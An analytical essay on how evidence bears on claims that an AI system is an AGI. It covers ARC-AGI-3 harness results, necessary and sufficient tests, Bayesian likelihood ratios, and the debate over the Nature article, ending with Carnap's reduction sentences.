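
The difference came from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools and what information carries over between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

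ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much reasoning it should do. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different rows, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. At the "high" setting the gap is wider, 54.8% against 99.9%. In the bottom row, where reasoning is set to "none", there should be little reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still makes a very large difference, so the rest of the saved conversation probably matters too.

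The Next Web's headline is true, but the 62.7% also came from a harness, since a model can't play a game without a program to show it the screen and pass on its moves. Astra got the lower score with a program that drops its hidden reasoning between requests, and the higher score with one that keeps it. ARC Prize also tried a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat solver and a patrol solver. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, and it makes sense to attribute the other two scores to the model and its harness combined.

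The same model can therefore fail in one arrangement and pass in another without contradiction. The claim "if a system is an AGI, it passes" is about systems, so anyone who uses it has to say what the system includes.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. One reason to use it is to compare different companies' models on equal terms. Another is that a custom harness can contain its designer's ideas about how to play. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, so much of the credit for the higher score belongs to the people at Duke. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without their harness.

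The adapter is a different sort of help, because storing and condensing a conversation gives the model no information about how to play. The human players also had their memories. A woman who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her own brief notes would probably play badly too, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The adapter score therefore seems the better guide to whether a system is an AGI.

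OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar complaint in July. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but its complaint could still be right.

The same difficulty comes up with simpler tests. The 2025 forum post also criticized OpenAI's o4-mini for being unable to play hangman. The model had picked the word "butterfly" and then answered that it contained no B. A reader replied that o4-mini played hangman well for them. Even if playing hangman is necessary for AGI, a couple of bad games are weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

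Astra's score of 99.9% also doesn't show that it is an AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when it published Astra's scores. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also called the result impressive but not proof. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that month that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a test. Astra's score does counter the objection that a language model can't work out an unfamiliar game, without instructions, about as quickly as people do.

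### Checking the test against ordinary people

To refute a claim that a test is necessary, we need something that falls under the concept but fails the test. The best candidate is a paradigm case, an example that every party accepts. For general intelligence, the usual one is an ordinary human being. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* calls the human mind "our only existence proof of general intelligence", so ARC Prize has little reason to object to this check.

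ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games is about humans as a group. About ten people tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one game but only six out of twelve finished another. Presumably the six who didn't finish also had general intelligence, in which case finishing every game is not necessary for having it.

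ARC-AGI-2 is similar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The average human score is usually quoted as 60%, though *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it isn't clear which puzzles that average covers. If the figure is roughly right, a typical person would miss the competition's 85% mark, so reaching 85% isn't necessary for general intelligence.

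A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 isn't necessary either. To reach it without the bonus, a person would have to finish every level of every game in no more moves than the middle finisher. Taking twice as many moves on a level earns only 25% for that level. The original standard was higher. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a comparison with the second-best of ten players, a standard most players would necessarily miss. Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90%, but that is hard to reconcile with a game that half the players didn't finish.

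Astra's 62.7% is well short of 100%, but we can't say that it is below the level of an ordinary human unless we know what a typical person would score on the same games.

The trouble comes from the phrase "any skill a human can". If it means any skill that some human can acquire, an AGI has to match the best of a large group at everything, and no individual person would qualify. If it means any skill that a typical human can acquire, typical humans must be able to reach the pass mark. The argument against Cowen holds on either reading, because 3% is far below both standards.

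A blind person can't play the games on a screen. The natural response is to offer a version that works by touch, since the test is meant to measure reasoning, not eyesight. But anyone who says this accepts that we should change the test conditions when they keep someone from showing the ability, and OpenAI could say the same about the adapter.

### Twelve requirements

We could list the things that any AGI must do instead of relying on one test. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements with a test for each, together called the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB). The system receives a stream of ten-bit inputs, such as 0100110010, and has to predict the next one. The inputs have no outside meaning, so a system can't easily succeed by using knowledge absorbed from human writing.

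Failing any of the twelve tests rules a system out, but passing them all isn't sufficient, partly because the tests are public and someone could design a program around them. Šprogar therefore takes a pass seriously only if the developers didn't know the tests, and says nobody has reported one.

Why doesn't a long enough list of necessary conditions add up to a sufficient one? Call the requirements R₁ to R₁₂. If each is necessary for the concept C, then so are all of them together:

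C → (R₁ and R₂ and … and R₁₂)

The list is sufficient only if it is complete, meaning that nothing outside the concept meets every requirement. For example, a square must have four sides, and they must be equal, but a diamond shape can meet both requirements without being a square. Adding right angles completes the list, as we can confirm by checking it against the definition of a square. People who disagree about what AGI is have no such definition, so they can't tell whether a list of twelve or even fifty requirements is complete.

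Šprogar calls the twelve requirements necessary but not sufficient, but also says, puzzlingly, that a clearly unintelligent system that met all twelve would refute the hypothesis. Such a system would only show that the requirements aren't sufficient, which Šprogar already accepts. To refute the claim that they are necessary, we would need something intelligent that fails to meet one.

Šprogar's first requirement is that every instance of a system starts learning from exactly the same state, with no knowledge of its surroundings. Human babies don't meet this requirement, if only because their genes differ. Šprogar allows for built-in biases that make learning possible. These might cover the basic ideas about objects and physics that ARC-AGI assumes, but not the differences between babies. Šprogar's test is also weaker than the requirement, because it compares fresh copies of a system, and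 Šprogar concedes that this can't reveal knowledge all the copies share.

The second requirement is determinism, which means that the same inputs always leave the system in the same state. Šprogar argues that neurons are deterministic for practical purposes, apart from minor random effects. We can't test this on a whole person, because no one can live the same childhood twice. But if we learned that random effects in the brain were large enough that a person with exactly the same experiences might have turned out slightly differently, we would still consider people intelligent. Determinism is therefore not part of what general intelligence means, and the case for requiring it would have to rest on some law about how intelligence can arise.

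Adding requirements to a list makes it more complete, but also more likely to exclude a real AGI by mistake. If each of twelve requirements independently had a 95% chance of being necessary, the chance that all twelve were necessary would be 0.95^12, or about 54%.

### Tests chosen from current weaknesses

ARC Prize's design principle is "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". This is a good way to find tests that current systems fail, and so to refute premature claims about them. But a task can be hard for current systems for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. Judging by Astra's scores, ARC-AGI-3 was hard largely because models kept losing what they had already worked out, a problem that fairly ordinary software dealt with.

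The designers couldn't predict which weaknesses would last. ARC Prize had expected that even machines that solved the games might need many more actions than people, and that this gap would last. But with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Publishing a weakness also gives developers a target. The original puzzles went unbeaten from 2019 to 2024, but Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter after about five months. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

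Roitblat mentions that some people call this moving the goalposts. The charge is unfair if nobody said that passing would settle the question. It is fairer against anyone who used the low scores to argue that AGI was a long way off, as the 2025 forum post did with o3's 3%. Failing a necessary test shows that a system isn't an AGI, but not how much work it would take to build one that passes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and Astra came out a little over four months after that model.

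We could instead choose necessary tests by asking what general intelligence must involve, regardless of what machines are bad at. Counting and following a simple explanation would both qualify. These tests are much less likely to exclude a real AGI by mistake, but today's leading models would pass most of them, so the tests would rule out hardly any of the systems people disagree about.

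## How strongly a result supports the conclusion

Hardly any test in the dispute over AGI is strictly necessary or sufficient. Ordinary people can fail ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test without convincing many people that it was intelligent. Passing either test still seems to be some evidence of general intelligence. To judge how strong that evidence is, we have to ask how much the result should change our confidence that a system is generally intelligent.

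### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The strength of a test depends on two probabilities. The true-pass rate, P(pass | C), is the probability that a system passes if the concept applies to it. The false-pass rate, P(pass | ¬C), is the probability that it passes if the concept doesn't apply. Here C again means that the concept applies, and the vertical line means "given". The true-pass rate divided by the false-pass rate is the likelihood ratio of a pass. If this ratio is 4, systems with general intelligence are four times as likely to pass as systems without it.

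In *Mixing Methods*, a paper on evidence in political science, Humphreys and Jacobs describe a necessary test as one with a true-pass rate of exactly 1 and a sufficient test as one with a false-pass rate of exactly 0.

We also need a prior, which is how confident we were before we saw the result. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, combines it with the two rates:

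P(C | pass) = P(C) × P(pass | C) ÷ [P(C) × P(pass | C) + P(¬C) × P(pass | ¬C)]

The rule is easier to follow with counts of systems than with probabilities. The political scientist Andrew Bennett, writing about historical explanations, gives an example with a prior of 0.40, a true-pass rate of 0.20 and a false-pass rate of 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to machines. If 400 of 1,000 systems are AGIs, 80 of those 400 will pass, and so will 30 of the other 600. So 80 of the 110 systems that pass are AGIs, and our confidence that a system is an AGI should be 80/110, or 0.73, after it passes. Of the 890 systems that fail, 320 are AGIs, so our confidence after a fail should be 0.36.

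A shortcut is to use odds. The odds before the test are 400 to 600, or 2/3. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 8/3, or a probability of 0.73.

### Four tests from political science

Political scientists often have to explain events that happened only once. Someone who wants to know why the United States dropped no more nuclear weapons after 1945 can't run the Cold War again, and has to judge each explanation by scattered pieces of evidence. Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four kinds of test, with names that suit a murder inquiry:

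- A straw in the wind points weakly one way, like the discovery that the suspect owed the victim money.
- A hoop test is one that a true explanation has to get through, like showing that the suspect was in town that day. Plenty of innocent people were in town too.
- A smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers are never found holding one.
- A doubly decisive test, such as a clear film of the killer's face, convicts one suspect and clears the rest.

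Early accounts, including Bennett's, defined these tests by whether passing them was necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. Passing a hoop test was necessary, passing a smoking-gun test was sufficient, passing a doubly decisive test was both, and passing a straw-in-the-wind test was neither.

Bennett later withdrew the words "necessary" and "sufficient" as misleading, because evidence never makes us completely certain that an explanation is true or false. An explanation nobody has thought of may fit better, some evidence is always out of reach, and people make measurement mistakes. A system can also fail a test because of an assumption about how to run it. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended on software that discarded the model's reasoning between requests.

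The four names are still useful as descriptions of strength. In the table, the smoking-gun row uses Bennett's figures, and the rates in the other rows are invented for comparison. Every row uses a prior of 0.40.

| Test | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
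| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Passing the hoop test is only slightly stronger evidence that a system is an AGI than passing the straw-in-the-wind test. The main difference is that failing the hoop test is stronger evidence that a system is not an AGI. Only 20 of the 400 AGIs fail it, compared with 240 of the 600 other systems, so a system that fails has an 8% chance of being an AGI.

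The prior matters as much as the test, so people who agree exactly about how good the tests are can still disagree about whether a system is an AGI. Humphreys and Jacobs imagine a crowd in which almost everyone is innocent. Innocent people rarely hold smoking guns, but if there are enough of them, most of the people holding smoking guns will be innocent. Similarly, someone who thought a system had only a 1% chance of being an AGI should move to about 4% after it passed Bennett's test, and someone who was 95% sure should still be 70% sure after it failed the hoop test.

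A result can fit a hypothesis and still count against it by fitting the alternative better. A witness in a Turing test who instantly multiplies two eight-digit numbers might be a human prodigy, but the judge should suspect a machine.

The rates are hard to estimate. Doctors can estimate them for a medical test by trying it on patients known to have a disease and on others known not to have it. Nobody can do this for AGI, because there is no agreed collection of AGIs to test. The false-pass rate is easier to estimate, since there are many systems that nobody considers generally intelligent. The programs that passed the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-2 presumably belong to this group, so that test's false-pass rate is probably well above zero. For the rest we have to rely on judgement, and the numbers here only show what follows from a given judgement.

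### Training for the test

A false-pass rate of 0.05 might be about right for a test that nobody has prepared for. Suppose developers then train their systems for it, which raises the false-pass rate to 0.15 while the true-pass rate stays at 0.20. The same 80 AGIs pass, but so do 90 of the other systems instead of 30, so confidence after a pass falls from 0.73 to 80/170, or 0.47. The same score on the same questions now has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 4.

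Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that as more money has come to depend on benchmark scores, developers have more often trained systems on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. They cite a study of medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing from the question but became unreliable after small changes to the data. A model that gets the diagnosis right without the information a doctor would need is probably not reasoning as a doctor would.

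Training can also raise the pass rate of real AGIs. If it tripled both pass rates, to 0.60 for AGIs and 0.15 for other systems, the likelihood ratio of a pass would still be 4. If it raised them to 0.95 and 0.60, the smoking-gun test would become the hoop test in the table. A pass would then be only weak evidence that a system is an AGI, but a system that failed after so much training would be very unlikely to be one. So an old, heavily practised benchmark may still be useful for ruling systems out.

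Developers can also raise a false-pass rate without aiming at any particular test. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) makes this argument about consciousness. Language models learn from diaries, novels and other writing by conscious people, so we should expect them to produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not they have any. Better training makes these descriptions more persuasive but may also make them weaker evidence of feelings. The argument also applies to conversational tests of intelligence, though less well to tests that set a model new problems with checkable answers.

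### Adding tests together

Several weak results can make a strong case. When tests are independent, we multiply their likelihood ratios, so passing two smoking-gun tests like Bennett's gives a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16 and raises a prior of 0.40 to 0.91. Ten straw-in-the-wind tests that all point the same way give 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the same prior to 0.97, which is higher than the doubly decisive test alone raises it.

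Independence here means that, among systems that are not AGIs, passing one test doesn't make passing the other more likely. Scores on the two tests may still rise and fall together because AGIs do well on both, and this does no harm. But suppose the same training prepares systems for both tests, so that a system that is not an AGI has a 50% chance of passing the second test if it has passed the first, while an AGI has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio of the second pass is then only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and it raises our confidence from 0.73 to 0.76 instead of to 0.91.

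Developers usually report results on several benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists five typical ones, and two of them, GSM8K and MATH, are collections of maths problems. A model trained on millions of worked solutions would probably do well on both whether or not it was generally intelligent, so if it had already done well on GSM8K, success on MATH would add little evidence of general intelligence. Success on a test of something quite different, such as learning an unfamiliar game, would add more.

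### Turning money into a million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind and later Microsoft's AI chief, has proposed a test that seems much harder to fake than a conversation. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) reports that a machine would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by thinking of a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and offering the product for sale. Suleyman expected a machine to pass within two years. Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he was still describing the test as a milestone to watch for on the way to AGI.

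Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* explains that Suleyman proposed his test for "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help, rather than for AGI. It is a reasonable test of that capability, but passing or failing it is weak evidence about whether a program is AGI.

Most people have general intelligence but could not turn $100,000 into $1 million. Some who do are lucky, and a machine could also succeed through luck, or by being very good at online selling, even if it were bad at everything else. Suppose an AGI would have a 5% chance of succeeding and a capable system that is not an AGI would have a 3% chance. If our initial confidence that a system is an AGI were 0.40, a success would raise it to 0.53 and a failure would barely change it.

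A success would also be weaker evidence if the machine had many chances. If a company ran fifty copies of a system and announced only that at least one had made a million dollars, the chance of that result would be 92% for an AGI and 78% for the other system. The likelihood ratio would fall from 1.7 to 1.2. The success rate would be far more informative, since a system that made a million dollars in half of its attempts would be hard to explain by luck.

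### The argument in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that there was already enough evidence to answer yes. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They took people as paradigm cases of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator as a paradigm case of something that lacks it, however good it is at sums.

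We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do and by the problems they solve. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a proposal to judge machines in the same way, summarized as "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." This method resembles multiplying likelihood ratios, though the proposal gives no numbers.

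Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the article, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, at the level of the Turing test, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the article, the leading models had already reached the lower two tiers.

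The lowest tier, conversation, is a hoop test because almost anything with general intelligence can pass it, but so can many systems without general intelligence. The superhuman tier is closer to a smoking-gun test. Hardly any people make revolutionary discoveries, so a system's failure to make one is almost no evidence against its general intelligence. The expert tier lies between these two, and most of the support for the conclusion has to come from it. Passing the conversational tier as well adds little, since nearly every system that can do PhD-level work in several fields can also hold a conversation.

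### Whether autonomy and a body are necessary

Chen and colleagues also argue that several things language models lack, including autonomy and a body, are not necessary for general intelligence. They concede that models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but compare them with an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. As for a body, they say that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

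Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the comparison with the oracle needs much more argument. General intelligence plausibly includes the ability to form new goals in new situations, and a machine that only answers questions, even perfectly, would not have it. Conner also points out that Hawking had a body and goals of his own. Another commenter, Daniel Story, says that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse anyone who mentions controlling a body of bias towards humans. They could answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task, but catching a ball surely takes some cognitive skill.

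A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) gives a better argument for autonomy. In a truly new situation nobody has said what the task is, so a generally intelligent system has to work out for itself what is worth doing. The commenter argues that if it can't, the general intelligence belongs to the user. This requirement seems too strict. A consultant who only worked on problems her clients brought her could still be generally intelligent, although she would have to set herself smaller goals along the way.

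Another commenter replies that models trained to reason already set and revise such subgoals, and that companies have a reason to stop them from going further, because a product with unpredictable goals would be unsafe. If so, many AGIs would fail a test of autonomy because their makers had limited their autonomy. Failing would then be weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, even if autonomy and intelligence normally go together.

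### The same behaviour from a different source

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that we judge people's intelligence by their behaviour, but denies that we should judge machines this way. In comments at Daily Nous, he compares the problem to telling whether a piece of fruit is real. A glance is enough in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit, and that we might be holding one. We can attribute what a person says to intelligence because we already know that people have brains like ours and, usually, no one feeding them answers. But we know that engineers built the machine, and it would be irrational to ignore this.

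How strongly a pass supports the conclusion depends on its likelihood ratio, which can differ between people and machines. Suppose that people with a good general understanding of a subject have a 70% chance of passing a written exam, and that people without it have a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 70, which would raise a prior of 0.40 to 0.98. Suppose also that a machine trained on much of the internet has a 70% chance of passing if it has the understanding and a 35% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is then 2, and identical answers on the same exam would raise a prior of 0.40 to only 0.57.

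Maudlin's point also answers a complaint by Chen and colleagues that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for machines. We need less evidence for a stranger because our prior that they have general intelligence is already close to 1, based on the many people we have met.

When another commenter asked whether any performance could be enough by itself to show intelligence, Maudlin said no, because Block's look-up table would perform just as well. This goes too far, because the probability that an unintelligent system passes can be very close to zero even if it is possible in principle. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

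So Maudlin is right that the source of the behaviour affects how strong the evidence is, but we can't tell from this alone how much weaker the evidence has become. Learning more about the source could also strengthen it. A commenter at Leiter Reports points out that models no longer learn only by predicting text, but are also trained on large numbers of new problems with rewards for correct answers. The commenter thinks their success on unseen olympiad problems is hard to explain as text completion. Testing a model on problems written after its training ended would lower the false-pass rate further, although it might still have been trained on similar ones.

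Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain the behaviour of language models by the statistical optimisation of word prediction, so we don't need to credit them with intelligence. In effect, Vannacci is saying that we should expect the same behaviour from these models whether or not they are intelligent, which would make the likelihood ratio 1. Vannacci grants that the models' workings are often hard to trace step by step, but denies that this makes them mysterious.

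Knowing how engineers trained a system doesn't tell us how it solves a problem. If word prediction explained the behaviour well enough, people who understood it should have been able to predict which exams the models would pass, and mostly they could not. Bergen, one of the article's four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci would accept machine intelligence if someone showed that the known mechanism could not fully account for a machine's behaviour. In a longer version in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he says that such a proof is possible in principle but that nobody has given one. The condition nevertheless seems impossible to meet. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent.

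Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer evidence about how human and model processes differ. When people and models judged the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin and the models tended not to. This is a better kind of objection because it identifies further behaviour we can test. But it doesn't justify their conclusion that strong performance across many benchmarks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, at least if they mean that such performance is only weak evidence. They say that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks. A model that does well has therefore passed a hoop test, and how strongly many such tests support the conclusion depends on how independent they are.

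No amount of evidence of this kind would persuade Edward Feser. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that behaviour can't distinguish intelligence from a good simulation, and that we already know computers only simulate it. He compares computers to stage magicians. We know magicians use sleight of hand, so we know the trick isn't magic, however good it is. Likewise, he argues, we know computers process symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning. He says explicitly that this is a point about concepts and not a rival explanation of the evidence. His position amounts to a prior of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. Exam results therefore have no bearing on the dispute with Feser, which is about whether processing symbols by their form could ever amount to understanding.

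### A different ratio for each definition

The claim "This system is an AGI" is a different hypothesis under each definition of AGI, so the same result has a different likelihood ratio under each. Suppose one system learns unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, and another does an accountant's work for a month without direction. The table gives invented but plausible likelihood ratios and the confidence each would produce from a prior of 0.40.

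| Result | Chollet's definition (efficient learning) | OpenAI's charter (most valuable work) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns unfamiliar games efficiently | 9, giving 0.86 | 2, giving 0.57 |
| Does a month's accounting undirected | 1.4, giving 0.48 | 5, giving 0.77 |

A system's success at accounting is weak evidence of general intelligence on Chollet's definition, because the system might have learned accounting from an enormous number of examples. The number of examples doesn't matter on the charter's definition. The priors would usually differ between the two definitions as well.

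A definition can be so demanding that ordinary tests provide little evidence of whether a system meets it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the paper's requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't assess all of them. Incomplete coverage alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a high score would still be some evidence if systems that met the requirements tended to score higher than systems that didn't.

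*Turing cycles*, a blog post about Chen and colleagues' article in Nature, calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of abilities and suggests that the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another. On this view, the article's evidence may be strong for broad competence but weak for autonomy or efficient learning, and a single verdict on "general intelligence" would hide that difference.

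In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) try to deal with a similar problem in the study of consciousness. They treat no observable sign as necessary or sufficient, and estimate how strongly each feature of a system would support consciousness on each of thirteen theories and other views. Being made of biological neurons, for example, is strong evidence on some theories and almost irrelevant on others. They start every system at the same prior of one in six, calculate a separate probability for each view, and average the results, weighting each view by how plausible experts find it. For language models from 2024, the overall evidence was against consciousness, but on some views it was in favour.

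The average makes sense if the thirteen views are competing accounts of one thing, so that a system either is conscious or isn't and we don't know which account is right. Definitions of AGI don't obviously compete in this way. OpenAI and Chollet could agree on every fact about a machine and still apply the term differently. Averaging the probability that the machine can do most jobs with the probability that it learns as efficiently as a person would not give the probability of any single claim.

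## What rival parties agree to when they agree on a test

OpenAI and Chollet apply the term "AGI" differently, but they could still accept the same test. Accepting it would commit them to different things depending on the role they give it.

### Definitions as sets of systems

Each definition of AGI corresponds to the set of systems it counts as AGI, and each test to the set of systems that pass it. Someone who accepts a test as sufficient claims that every system that passes is in their set, while someone who accepts it as necessary claims that every system in their set passes.

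Let T be the set of systems that pass the test, and let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the sets of systems that each of three parties counts as AGI. The sign ⊆ means "is contained in", ∩ gives the overlap of two sets, and ∪ gives everything in at least one of them.

- If all three parties accept the test as sufficient, T is contained in each of their sets, so T ⊆ D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ D₃. The test passes only systems that every party counts as AGI.
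- If all three accept it as necessary, T contains each of their sets, so D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ D₃ ⊆ T. The test passes every system that any party counts as AGI.
- If all three accept it as both, then D₁ = T, D₂ = T and D₃ = T. The three definitions pick out exactly the same systems, even if they use different words.

So if the parties disagree about even one system, no test can be both necessary and sufficient for all of them.

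Suppose there are six systems, a to f. The first party counts {a, b, c} as AGI, the second counts {a, b, d} and the third counts {a, e}.

| System | First party | Second party | Third party | What agreed tests can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | AGI | AGI | AGI | It is AGI |
| b | AGI | AGI | Not AGI | Nothing |
| c | AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | Nothing |
| d | Not AGI | AGI | Not AGI | Nothing |
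| e | Not AGI | Not AGI | AGI | Nothing |
| f | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI | It is not AGI |

A test that all three accept as sufficient can pass only a, and a test that all three accept as necessary can fail only f. Systems b to e make up the undecided range, which agreed tests can't settle. Even though two of the three parties count b, it stays undecided because the third has no reason to accept as sufficient a test that b passes.

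Agreed tests can settle at most a and f here, and many would settle less. Everyone could accept a test as sufficient if nothing passes it, or as necessary if everything does, but neither test would settle anything. The highest and lowest tiers of evidence in Chen and colleagues' article, revolutionary discoveries and adequate conversation, come close to these extremes.

The first two parties alone would leave only c and d undecided, since they agree that a and b are AGI and that e and f are not. Adding the third party makes b and e undecided as well. A new definition can remove systems from the overlap or add systems to the combined set, but never the reverse, so each further rival either widens the undecided range or leaves it unchanged.

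A single extreme party can greatly widen the gap between the agreed necessary test and the agreed sufficient test. Feser thinks that no computer is intelligent, so if he takes part, no machine can ever pass an agreed sufficient test. At the other extreme, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that ChatGPT and its competitors already had the key property of generality. They compared these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable computer from 1945 that we now recognise as the first general-purpose one. If they take part, the ChatGPT of 2023 has to be able to pass any agreed necessary test. That would exclude ARC-AGI-3, on which much later models scored below 1%.

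Both of these extremes appeared on a panel that the psychologist Anna Ivanova described to IEEE Spectrum. One speaker said that AGI might never happen and another said that it already had. No agreed test could have settled for both of them whether the systems the second speaker had in mind were AGI. A report that "everyone" accepts a test may cover only the people who were consulted.

Two people can also say they accept the same test but give it different roles. Suppose Ann accepts it as sufficient and Bob accepts it as necessary. Then every system that Bob counts as AGI passes the test, and Ann counts every system that passes as AGI, so she counts every system that Bob does. But they agree less than they seem to, because when a system passes, Ann will say that it is AGI and Bob will say only that it has met one requirement.

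### Carnap's reduction sentences

In 1936 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a way of fixing what a term such as "soluble" means for some cases while leaving the rest open. In the logic he used, a conditional is true whenever its "if" half is false. So if we defined a soluble thing as one that dissolves whenever it is put in water, a wooden match that was burned yesterday and never put in water would count as soluble.

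Carnap avoided this by putting the test first:

*If someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves.*

This is a reduction sentence. It tells us what to call things that have been in water, and has no consequences for the match.

Carnap also allowed a pair of sentences, one giving a condition for applying the term and the other a condition for withholding it. The two can rely on different tests. For AGI, such a pair might be:

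*If a system takes the first test and passes, it is an AGI.*

*If a system takes the second test and fails, it is not an AGI.*

The first test is sufficient and the second is necessary. Together they don't settle whether a system qualifies if it fails the first and passes the second, or if nobody has tested it.

Scientists can add pairs of tests as they learn more, and each new pair may cover cases that the earlier ones left open. This can shrink the range of open cases until only the parties' real disagreements remain. It is compatible with the earlier result about widening, because adding parties can create more disagreements.

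As Carnap noticed, a pair of reduction sentences also implies a factual claim, that nothing will ever pass the sufficient test and fail the necessary one. Such a thing would both be an AGI and not be one. Suppose a group in 1960 had agreed that beating the world chess champion was sufficient for general intelligence and that answering simple questions in English was necessary. They would have had to give up one of the two when IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the champion.

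Carnap's case is easier in one respect. When chemists leave open whether a burned match was soluble, usually no one has a firm view, so they can extend the term without overruling anybody. The parties to the AGI dispute often hold firm, conflicting views on the open cases, so adopting any new rule that covers b means siding with some of them against others.

### Driving toward a vague region

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region with vague boundaries that we are driving toward. The American Midwest is one such region. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the first question was whether Brockman considered North Dakota, where he grew up, to be part of the Midwest. He did, but some people wouldn't. A woman driving from Seattle to Chicago can't name the moment she enters the Midwest, but she knows that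 she started outside it and will be in it when she arrives.

On this view, the undecided range is a period of progress that a developer passes through. Brockman described AGI in much the same way later in the interview. He said OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere in a run of models, maybe with the previous one, maybe with Astra and maybe with the next one.

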